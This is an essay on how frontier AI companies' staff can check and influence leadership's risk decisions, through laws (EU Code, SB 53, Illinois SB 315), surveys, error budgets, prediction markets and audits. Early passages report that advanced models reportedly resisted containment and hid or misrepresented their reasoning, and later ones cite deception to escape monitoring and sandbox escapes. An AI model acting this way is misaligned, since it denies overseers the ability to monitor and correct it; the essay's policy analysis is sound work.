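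By September 2026, some employees wanted to work together to enforce their companies' promises. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", as quoted in The Irish Times. She encouraged employees who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use the leverage this gave them.

*Scoop*, an article by Mills (2026) published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others were not convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

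This debate is partly about how likely a disaster is. According to the sources, the strongest internal models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the newest models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it. If these accounts are right, the companies are losing one of the main tools they would need to estimate the risk.

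Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing these models could mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Mills also writes that "multiple" employees felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. She does not say how many people were in either group, so these views cannot be attributed to all of her two dozen sources, some of whom worked outside the companies.

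OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

Anthropic's reply is the more useful of the two, because employees who worked on the model in its example would know whether the delay happened and how long it lasted. But neither company said how much risk it would accept, or what would make it stop. An employee who fears that executives will choose profit needs to know what those executives would give up, and one delay is only a little evidence of that.

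Keeping the strongest models inside the companies would also make executives' choices harder to see. Outsiders can at least test a released model. When he signed the July letter, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules for public models alone could push the most advanced abilities into private systems "beyond independent scrutiny". Employees would then be almost the only people who could tell if a company had broken a promise.

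### What the surveys can bear

Interviews and letters can show that some people inside a company hold a view, but not how many. No public survey has measured, in a representative sample of staff at the leading AI companies, how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much risk they would accept, and whether they trust their executives. Existing surveys cover other people or other questions.

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a finding by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. But the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy concerns" that felt professionally risky to raise, so the 82% would include someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration.

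"AI workers" is also a very wide group, which could include both a researcher at Anthropic and someone who adds a chatbot to a shopping website. Applying the 82% to frontier companies would require knowing how many respondents worked at them and how the agency found its respondents. A random sample of 200 people would have a margin of error of only about five percentage points, but if the agency had recruited people who already wanted to complain, even 20,000 responses would not correct the bias.

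The survey can reasonably support the much weaker claim that some people who work with AI keep quiet about problems because they fear for their careers. The most common reason respondents gave was fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%), followed by fear of losing equity (40%). Both fears are plausible at frontier companies, because there are few such employers and their shares are worth a lot.

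The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has surveyed insiders at AI companies, though less formally. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, the host reported that most respondents did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half were not confident that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. All of them doubted that regulators would understand their concerns or be able to act on them.

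Unanimous answers are rare in large and varied groups, so that last result suggests a small sample, or one made up of people with similar views. The host also described the separate interviews behind AIWI's work as being with a hundred insiders, but Koch said they were with 170 governance researchers and "some insiders". The finding about self-doubt is still interesting, because an employee who isn't sure that a problem is serious will probably wait for more evidence, and her executives may take her silence for agreement.

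AIWI has since designed a better survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI doesn't record their IP addresses. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that allow an initial identity check, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for contradictory answers.

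These checks should make the results more trustworthy, but participation is voluntary, and employees with a grievance have more reason to spend 15 minutes on a whistleblowing charity's questionnaire. The questions cover concerns, barriers to raising them and the available channels, but not acceptable risk. AIWI has promised a report but does not plan to compare companies, so the report probably won't show whether staff at OpenAI trust their leaders less than staff at Anthropic do.

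Some evidence suggests that AI researchers in general are less worried than the people in the news. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what concerned them most about AI, and *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) gives the answer "our survey suggests not". But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as her main worry, because it is already happening. Nolan notes that when the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2022 for the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, the typical answer was 5%. The two surveys may not conflict, and neither was a survey of frontier-company staff.

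### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Employees have good reasons to keep their objections private. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", as quoted by The Hill. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. Some people who spoke to Gladstone that year had concluded that they would lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. Other employees have been afraid of looking alarmist, according to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation.

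Money can keep people quiet even without the threat in OpenAI's old exit agreements, which The Information reports the company has since dropped. People who resign still lose their unvested shares, and those who keep shares may lose money if their criticism lowers the price. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Many people found his warning more credible because, as he told Axios, he had "nothing to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held shares in OpenAI, which he had also criticised.

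His remark suggests that employees may also have a reason to overstate risk. Some investors may hear a warning about dangerously powerful AI as good news about the product, so an employee with shares could profit from sounding worried. Concern for reputation can also lead people to overstate or understate risk. An engineer who talks about extinction might struggle to find a job at a company whose chief executive dislikes talk of "doom", but could win respect among colleagues at Anthropic, which attracts people who take the danger seriously. This may partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed the July letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's.

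Resignations can also lower the average level of concern inside a company without anyone changing their mind. If the most worried employees leave, a survey a month later would make the company look more confident.

Journalists rely on the people who will talk to them. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July, according to Trask's LinkedIn figures. If only 1% of them thought their executives were out of touch, that would be 160 people, and a good reporter could find two dozen of them. The resulting report could look the same whether 1% or half of the staff held that view.

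Journalists and executives can get very different impressions of what the same staff think. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 think it is taking too much risk and 700 don't. One in ten of the worried employees talks to a journalist, compared with one in a hundred of the others, so the journalist hears from 30 critics and seven defenders. Criticism feels dangerous at staff meetings, so only one in 20 of the worried employees speaks up there, compared with one in ten of the others. The executives therefore hear from 15 critics and 70 supporters. Critics make up 30% of the staff, but 81% of the employees the journalist hears from and 18% of those the executives hear from.

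The executives and the newspaper would both be honestly reporting what they had heard, but the executives' critics would think them out of touch, and the executives would think the story badly exaggerated. Employees can also mistake the views they hear for the views of all staff. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that his message was "what we've all been saying", but people who disagreed with it had less reason to be in that chat.

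## Legal duties to inform staff and hear their concerns

If executives hear from too few of their critics, a company can give worried employees a safe way to reach them. California has required the largest AI companies to do this since January 2026, though only for some of their staff, and Illinois will follow in 2027. Companies that follow the European Union's voluntary code also write down how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. None of these rules requires a company to tell its staff how much risk its leaders accept or how much it spends on safety.

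### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act legally requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company must first write a framework that describes and justifies how it will determine whether its risks are acceptable.

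For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The company then explains how it uses the tiers and why they keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

The tiers resemble the capability thresholds that companies already use, but companies would also have a duty to justify them. In the pathogen example, the company might set a tier at the point where a model gives real help with making a pathogen, and require filters that stop 99% of attempts. It would then have to explain why 99% is enough. A good explanation would include a limit on the remaining risk, so anyone who read it would know which of the two managers had the company's tolerance right.

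The Code doesn't require an explanation that good. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use a word such as "moderate" to do so. Both managers could approve a framework that accepts "moderate" risk and still disagree about what it allows.

A company must also leave a safety margin, as Benjamin and colleagues recommended after studying the shuttle. The margin has to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" and lets the company decide how large it should be.

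The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far, and the assumptions behind that estimate. This could be very useful to staff. If leaders expected to cross the next tier in March but the safeguards team expected to finish its work in September, an employee who knew both dates could raise the problem well before the model existed.

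Before putting a model on the market, the company also writes a report for the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the company must update the report. OpenAI's promise to record what would undermine its reasons for accepting a risk closely follows the requirement to list these conditions.

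### Who sees the documents

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also receives the model report, from which a company may remove only what national security law requires. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Samwald and colleagues don't guarantee employees any particular version. An AI Office official may therefore be able to read why a chief executive approved a release even if the company's own safety researchers can't.

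Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Code has made companies more precise. Stelling and colleagues found no company that paired a severity of harm with a probability in its public framework, and several of the companies they studied have signed the Code. The versions the AI Office holds may be more detailed.

The Code also requires the company to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or isn't being followed. The review must record any cases in which the company didn't follow its framework, and why. The review would help employees who suspect that exceptions are becoming routine, but the company has no duty to show it to them.

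### Responsibility and resources

The Code requires companies to decide who is responsible for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the teams doing the work. It describes one arrangement that a company can adopt to show that it has done this properly:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks that their work creates.
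- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and has no responsibility for research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit, who can check executives' claims from inside the company, reports to the board on whether the system works.

Giving the monitoring job to a separate executive should help staff, because they can take a concern to someone who won't miss a product deadline by acting on it. The Code relaxes some of these conditions for small and medium-sized companies.

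Boards and executives must also oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for managing risk. The Code names staff, money, access to information, and compute. This is the closest any of these rules comes to a safety budget, and it is good that compute is included, given what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

Still, the provision would probably have done little for that team, because the Code sets no minimum share and doesn't require a company to publish the amount or tell staff. OpenAI could have replied that the team's compute was appropriate. A team doing basic research on future superintelligence also might not qualify, because the provision covers people responsible for managing the risks of the company's models.

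A signatory must keep track of its key decisions about systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. If those records included refused requests for compute, the AI Office could compare the refusals with what the company had promised, but employees would have to rely on the AI Office to ask for the records.

### What counts as a healthy risk culture

A company that signs the Code promises to "promote a healthy risk culture". Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of evidence that it has done so:

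- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss decisions about systemic risk openly and challenge them.
- The people who assess risk have enough independence to be unbiased, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and understand the framework.
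- Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

Leaders who did all this would make their framework much more visible. But these are examples of good signs, not separate duties, so a company could skip the survey and point to a different good sign.

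A company could also get good survey results even if its staff think it takes far too much risk. The suggested questions cover whether employees understand the framework and feel able to object, but not whether they agree with the level of risk or could say what it is. An employee can fully understand a vague framework and still not know her company's risk tolerance.

The UK's National Audit Office (2024) reported that 59% of Bank of England staff surveyed in 2023 felt free to speak their mind without fear of negative consequences. That is rather low for an institution that helps to supervise risk at other institutions, but the Bank deserves credit that outsiders can see the figure. The Code doesn't require AI companies to publish such results or show them to staff.

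A company-wide average can also hide the answers that matter most. Suppose 50 of a company's 5,000 employees assess the dangers of its models. If all 50 went from feeling comfortable raising concerns to being afraid to, the company's overall score would fall by one percentage point. A useful survey would report these teams' answers separately, while keeping the groups large enough that managers can't guess who gave which answer.

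### Signatories and legal force

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta was not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so it doesn't cover the many signatories that are small companies.

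Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies either way. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. Other companies have to show compliance by other means. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, request access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A missing justification for accepting a risk would be a much stronger basis for using these powers than a missing staff survey. The missing survey would be a weak basis because the company could have chosen another way to promote a healthy culture.

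### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert tracks its status). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws, contains the full text.

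A large company must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, safeguards and internal governance. It doesn't have to state in the framework how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place, or how much it spends on them. But it must comply with whatever it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An employee who finds her company breaking its own framework can therefore point to a possible violation of state law.

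The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, or about $1 million every 72 minutes. Its executives would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law enforces only the current wording, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep that wording noncommittal. For example, Anthropic's promise to "strongly consider pausing" would be very hard to break.

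### Who can use California's channel

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophe, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but a researcher who works on how to train them, as Jacob Coxon did, might well not, even though such researchers may be among the first to notice that something has changed.

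Large companies must give covered employees an anonymous way to report a violation of SB 53's safety rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

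Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. In the invented company whose executives heard from 15 critics and 70 supporters, the directors would at least see the objections that critics had submitted through the channel, whatever people said at staff meetings.

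Covered employees can also report to the attorney general or a federal authority. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, which is a heavy burden, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report. The protection covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not posts on X.

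Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But the company doesn't have to let them use the anonymous channel, and SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report a danger that doesn't break any rule.

For covered employees, that protection goes beyond Anthropic's policy on noncompliance, which is limited to breaches of the company's own rules. The three Anthropic employees imagined earlier show how far it extends:

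- The first, who learned that the chief executive had skipped a required approval, can report a failure to comply with the framework.
- The second accepts the company's estimate that the risk is low but thinks that no private company should run it. He would struggle to call a risk that he considers low a "specific and substantial danger", so he probably still has nothing to report.
- The third thinks the evidence is too weak for a rating of "very low". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. She would need to show more than a difference of judgement.

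Large companies must also report to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could matter more as companies keep their strongest models to themselves. But they are exempt from the state's public records law, so employees cannot compare them with what they see at work.

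The first official evidence about how the channel works is due in 2027, in the attorney general's annual report on what covered employees have reported and the Office of Emergency Services' report on safety incidents. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may show that staff are using the law but not at which companies. The attorney general's report will also leave out concerns raised only through a company's own channel.

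### Illinois, New York and the White House

Illinois and New York have copied much of SB 53, with changes that affect staff. The table compares all five measures.

| Measure | Must leaders tell staff their risk tolerance? | Must they tell staff the safety budget? | Must the company hear complaints? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (voluntary) | No, but they must justify it to the AI Office | No, but the board and executives must oversee resources | Channels and surveys are examples of good practice |
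| California, SB 53 | No, only publish capability thresholds | No | Yes, from covered employees |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, only publish capability thresholds, from 2028 | No | Yes, from covered employees, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, only publish a safety framework, from 2027 | No | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law's whistleblowing rules start in January 2027, a year before its requirements for safety frameworks and audits. SB 315 requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an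 advance on California. The two laws also define covered employees in almost the same words.

The main novelty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is its audit requirement. A large company must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework and the Act's other transparency rules. The auditor sees unredacted documents, lists any material departures from the rules, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have enough authority to do their jobs. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions.

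Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses the auditor, so it could replace a critical one the following year.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that its filters will stop 99% of dangerous requests, and the auditor finds that they stop 97%. Staff would learn this from the published report, unless the company redacted it. But if the filters did stop 99%, the auditor would have no duty to consider whether 99% was enough. Such an audit could have caught Silicon Valley Bank's breach of its own limit, but it might well have missed the error in the NASA managers' risk estimate.

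The audit also doesn't have to cover the whistleblower channel, which is covered by a different section of the Act, so a company could receive a clean report while leaving employees' complaints unanswered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the Act requires safety frameworks much like California's, and that large developers must also register with the state and name responsible contacts. The Act doesn't require audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine reports that it has no whistleblower provisions. An employee in New York could read her company's framework but would have no channel under the Act for reporting a breach.

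The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives signatories' staff no legal right to learn about risk tolerance or safety budgets, or to have their concerns heard.

### Paperwork and its uses

A sceptic could say that these duties produce documents but change little. The accountancy body ACCA's *Risk Culture* warns that a "tick the box" approach to compliance is no substitute for managing risk. In its survey of organisations in general, 40% of respondents did not believe that people discussed risk enough at all levels. The law firm Akerman criticises California and New York more narrowly, for having no clear mechanism yet to verify that a company follows its own framework.

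More documents can also make the rules harder to find. OpenAI's duty to halt development appears in its Preparedness Framework, but its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out appears in its governance framework. An employee who had read only one would have missed half of the rule. The Bank of England, by contrast, cut the number of internal policies that staff should follow from 393 in 2020 to 78 in 2023 to make their responsibilities easier to understand, according to the National Audit Office.

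A written record gives staff something to cite when they raise a concern. An engineer who noticed that Anthropic's contractors were working without the bioweapon filters described in its February report could show that a stated protection was missing. Without the report, she could only have said that the system seemed unsafe, and her manager could have disagreed. Under the Code, such a gap could also require the company to reconsider its justification for accepting the risk.

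This reply works only if the record is specific and staff can read it. The laws do less to encourage specificity than they might, because precise promises are easier for a company to break. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers and a written justification does encourage specificity, so it is more valuable to staff than another hotline would be.

Access should be easier to fix, because companies that follow the Code already write a full justification for the AI Office and could give the same document to the employees who assess risk. Secrecy is a weak objection, since employees who test a model's most dangerous abilities already know some of the most sensitive facts about it.

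## Tools for checking leadership's assumptions: error budgets, internal forecasts, audits and embedded evaluators

An employee who could read her company's full justification for a risk would know what its leaders had assumed, but not whether those assumptions were right. Google uses error budgets to make its engineers and product developers work from the same measure of risk, and it has also let staff bet on the company's plans in internal markets. Both methods, though, depend on events that happen often enough to be counted. Auditors and outside evaluators can examine claims that most employees never get to check.

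### Google's error budgets

Google's developers want to launch new features, while its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, know that any launch could break something. Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering (SRE) at Google, decided that perfect reliability is the wrong target for almost any service. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that each step towards 100% reliability costs much more than the last and benefits users less.

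The business therefore picks a target below 100% and treats the difference as a budget. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* defines the error budget as one minus the availability target. A service that must work 99.9% of the time may fail for the other 0.1%, which is 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days.

Developers can spend those minutes on whatever launches they like. If a bad update takes the service down for 30 minutes, everyone working on it can see that 13.2 minutes remain, and the developers might try their next feature on 1% of users first. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks halts all changes and releases except urgent fixes. Google describes the halt as "permission to focus exclusively on reliability" rather than a punishment.

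According to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, error budgets remove a structural tension between developers and reliability engineers, because both groups judge the risk of a launch from the same data. An engineer who wants to stop a release can point to the minutes left in the budget instead of having to convince a manager that the release feels dangerous.

### A monthly ceiling on catastrophic risk

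A service recovers after an outage, so its operators can use up part of an error budget and then be more careful. If a company counted only actual catastrophes, its budget would look untouched until one happened, and by then it would be too late to be more careful. It would have to budget estimated risk instead.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project called for slowing AI research enough to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A ceiling on the risk in each month would limit how much risk a company may run in the meantime, which a target date alone doesn't do. Small monthly risks add up quickly. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each month, the chance over *n* months is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

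| Ceiling per month | Over one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 70% |

Even with a risk ceiling of 0.1% a month, a company that used all of it would have about a one in nine chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. If five companies did the same and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe in the first year would be nearly 6%.

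A ceiling would show staff that risky decisions compete with one another. Suppose a company's ceiling for July is 0.1%. A large training run would use 0.04%, wider internal use of a new model 0.03%, and a hacking test without safeguards 0.05%. The total is 0.12%, so leaders must drop something, postpone it or make it safer. Models already in use would count too. If each adds 0.01% a month, ten of them would use up the whole ceiling before any new project starts.

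An error budget's effect also depends on when it resets. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if a budget resets each month, an outage on the first day can freeze launches for weeks, while the same outage on day 28 may not stop any. Similarly, a company with a monthly risk ceiling could run one dangerous experiment on 31 July and another on 1 August without exceeding the ceiling in either month. A rolling 30-day period would prevent this by counting both experiments together.

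In O'Reilly's account of Google's approach, developers ideally use their entire error budget, since unused minutes mean they could have launched sooner. AI companies should not treat their catastrophe ceilings this way, because they would then take risks simply because they had room for them. The nuclear industry's ALARP rule is a better model, as it requires operators to keep reducing a risk that is already under the limit.

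### Who would make the estimate

Everyone at Google can agree that a service was down for 30 minutes, but nobody can look up whether a hacking test carried a 0.05% or 0.005% risk of catastrophe. The team that wants to run the test has an obvious reason to prefer the lower figure, which would reduce the July total in the example to 0.075% and allow everything to go ahead.

The chief executive could make the estimate, but then he would be measuring his own compliance. The company's risk staff know more and have less to gain, though their careers still depend on him. Outsiders are more independent but usually know less about the systems. Whoever makes the estimates, if they range from 0.01% to 1%, the company can't tell whether a project fits under a 0.1% ceiling. It could require, say, nine out of ten estimators to put the total below the ceiling, so that disagreement is at least a reason for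 delay. Even so, the ceiling is probably more useful for exposing inconsistent decisions than for approving individual ones.

Error budgets work better for the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe. For example, a company might let its agents work unmonitored for at most 0.1% of their time. If they work a million hours in a month, the budget is 1,000 hours. A two-hour monitoring failure that affected 600 agents would use 1,200 hours. The company would then start no new large runs until it was back within budget, and staff could check all of these numbers.

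Such a budget would be wrong for sandbox escapes, because none should be permitted. Teams might also underreport failures to keep their launches on schedule, so Google's insistence that a halt is not a punishment matters here too. And nobody knows how closely unmonitored hours track the risk of catastrophe.

### Prediction markets inside companies

Feynman found the gap between NASA's managers and engineers by asking each of them for a number in writing. A prediction market collects such numbers continuously. Staff trade a share that pays $1 if an event happens, such as a product launching by June. If the share trades at 70 cents, the price implies a chance of about 70%, and anyone who thinks that is too high can expect to profit by selling.

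The main study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), examined markets at Google, Ford and a company it calls Firm X, which their 2013 working paper names as Koch Industries. Companies use such markets to forecast sales, launch dates and demand for product features (Marginal Revolution, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*, 2015). Economists had reasons to expect poor results because few people traded, the rewards were weak, and some traders might have had a motive to push a price up or down.

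The markets nevertheless beat the forecasts of company experts at all three firms, reducing the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) by as much as 25%. Because the errors are squared, the typical miss shrinks by less than that. If an expert typically missed a sales figure by 10,000 vehicles, a market with 25% less squared error would typically miss by about 8,700, a useful but modest improvement.

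Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that Google's markets had a clear bias towards optimism. Newly hired employees tended to be optimistic, and the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. Frontier AI companies hire quickly and their staff hold valuable shares, so their markets could easily have the same bias. On questions about safety, an optimistic market would make leaders' assumptions look right even when they were wrong.

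People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so twenty forecasts from one room may contain much less information than twenty from across the company. Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers and other quantitatively minded employees took part more and did better, which meant traders were not typical of Google's workforce. A market price might therefore reflect the views of the company's keenest forecasters rather than those of the staff as a whole.

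Companies have been slow to adopt internal prediction markets. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and elsewhere. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report written for the lending platform Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) noted that Google had tried again with a new internal market.

### What anonymous staff forecasts could show

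A prediction market on human extinction would fail because nobody expects to collect the winnings. An employee who put the chance at 20% would have no reason to pay 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if it happens, so the price would stay near zero whatever employees believed. The company can avoid this problem by asking employees for anonymous probability estimates instead.

These tools still can't show whether leaders or staff are right about the risk of a rare event. Suppose leaders put the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a month and staff put it at 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe is only about 11% more likely if the leaders are right than if the staff are. It would take about 21 years without one for the evidence to favour the leaders' estimate by ten to one.

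Questions about ordinary deadlines and safeguards can be answered much sooner. Leaders might put a 90% chance on each new safeguard being ready before the model that needs it, while staff say 60%. If six of the next ten are ready in time, that result is about 22 times as likely under the staff's figure as under the leaders'. The leaders' release plans depend on assumptions like this, and leaders would find a year of such results hard to dismiss.

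A gap between staff forecasts and leadership's assumptions can be worth exposing even before anyone knows which is right. If the people building a safeguard give it a 60% chance of being ready for a model's release and the executives are planning on 90%, someone should ask what each group knows that the other doesn't. The staff might have seen test results that never reached the executives, or the executives might have already decided to delay the release.

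The people with the best information often work in very small groups, where it is hard to keep answers anonymous. Suppose a company reports that a nine-person team puts the chance of a serious incident at 2% on average. A tenth person joins and the average rises to 5%. If the other nine haven't changed their answers, anyone can work out that the newcomer answered 32%. Publishing the median and a rough range would hide individual answers better, but it would also hide the answer of the one person who has noticed something alarming. And an employee who fears her manager may give a safe answer even on an anonymous form.

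### Internal audit

Internal auditors gather new evidence, whereas forecasts depend on what staff already know or suspect. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI companies should have a team that reports to the board of directors and evaluates whether their risk management and governance work.

Schuett bases the structure on the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which divides the work much as the EU Code's example does. The auditors are independent of both the teams that create the risks and the specialists who monitor them, and they tell the board whether the whole arrangement works.

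A safety team might build a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons and measure how many it stops. An auditor would ask whether the test resembled real use, whether the filter was running everywhere the company claimed, and whether anyone with authority had read the result. The safety team can't easily audit the filter itself because it would be checking its own work.

Unlike a complaints channel, an audit also doesn't depend on someone coming forward. Nobody could complain that Anthropic's contractor system lacked bioweapon filters until someone noticed. An auditor could have checked whether each protection listed in the February risk report was in place on every system where people used the models, without any employee having to accuse a colleague.

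An auditor can check whether a company's leaders and board have decided how much risk to accept, though the decision itself is theirs. She might ask every executive who approves releases to write down the highest risk they would accept, then show the board the range of answers. If the answers differed by a factor of 100, the board would know that it had no working risk tolerance. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but they need not include this kind of check.

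Reporting to the board matters because, as Schuett warns, senior management can capture internal audit. At OpenAI, the chief executive accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, so an auditor who reported to him would be reviewing their own boss's decisions. Schuett also expects audits to slow work down and notes that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice, but this is hard when nobody is sure what good practice looks like.

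*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as how much technical information auditors need, whether to hire them as staff or bring them in from outside, and how often they should report. Staff auditors can see more confidential information, but outside auditors are less dependent on the company. An annual audit could easily examine safeguards on a model the company had already replaced, while continuous audits would interrupt the people doing the safety work.

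### The promises of September 2026

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about their abilities and safeguards. But testers who receive a nearly finished model can't see how the company trained it or what its staff argued about.

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman called the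 idea good and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

The bank comparison makes the plan look a little better than it is. The AI companies chose their evaluators and negotiated what they could see, which a bank doesn't do with its supervisor. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

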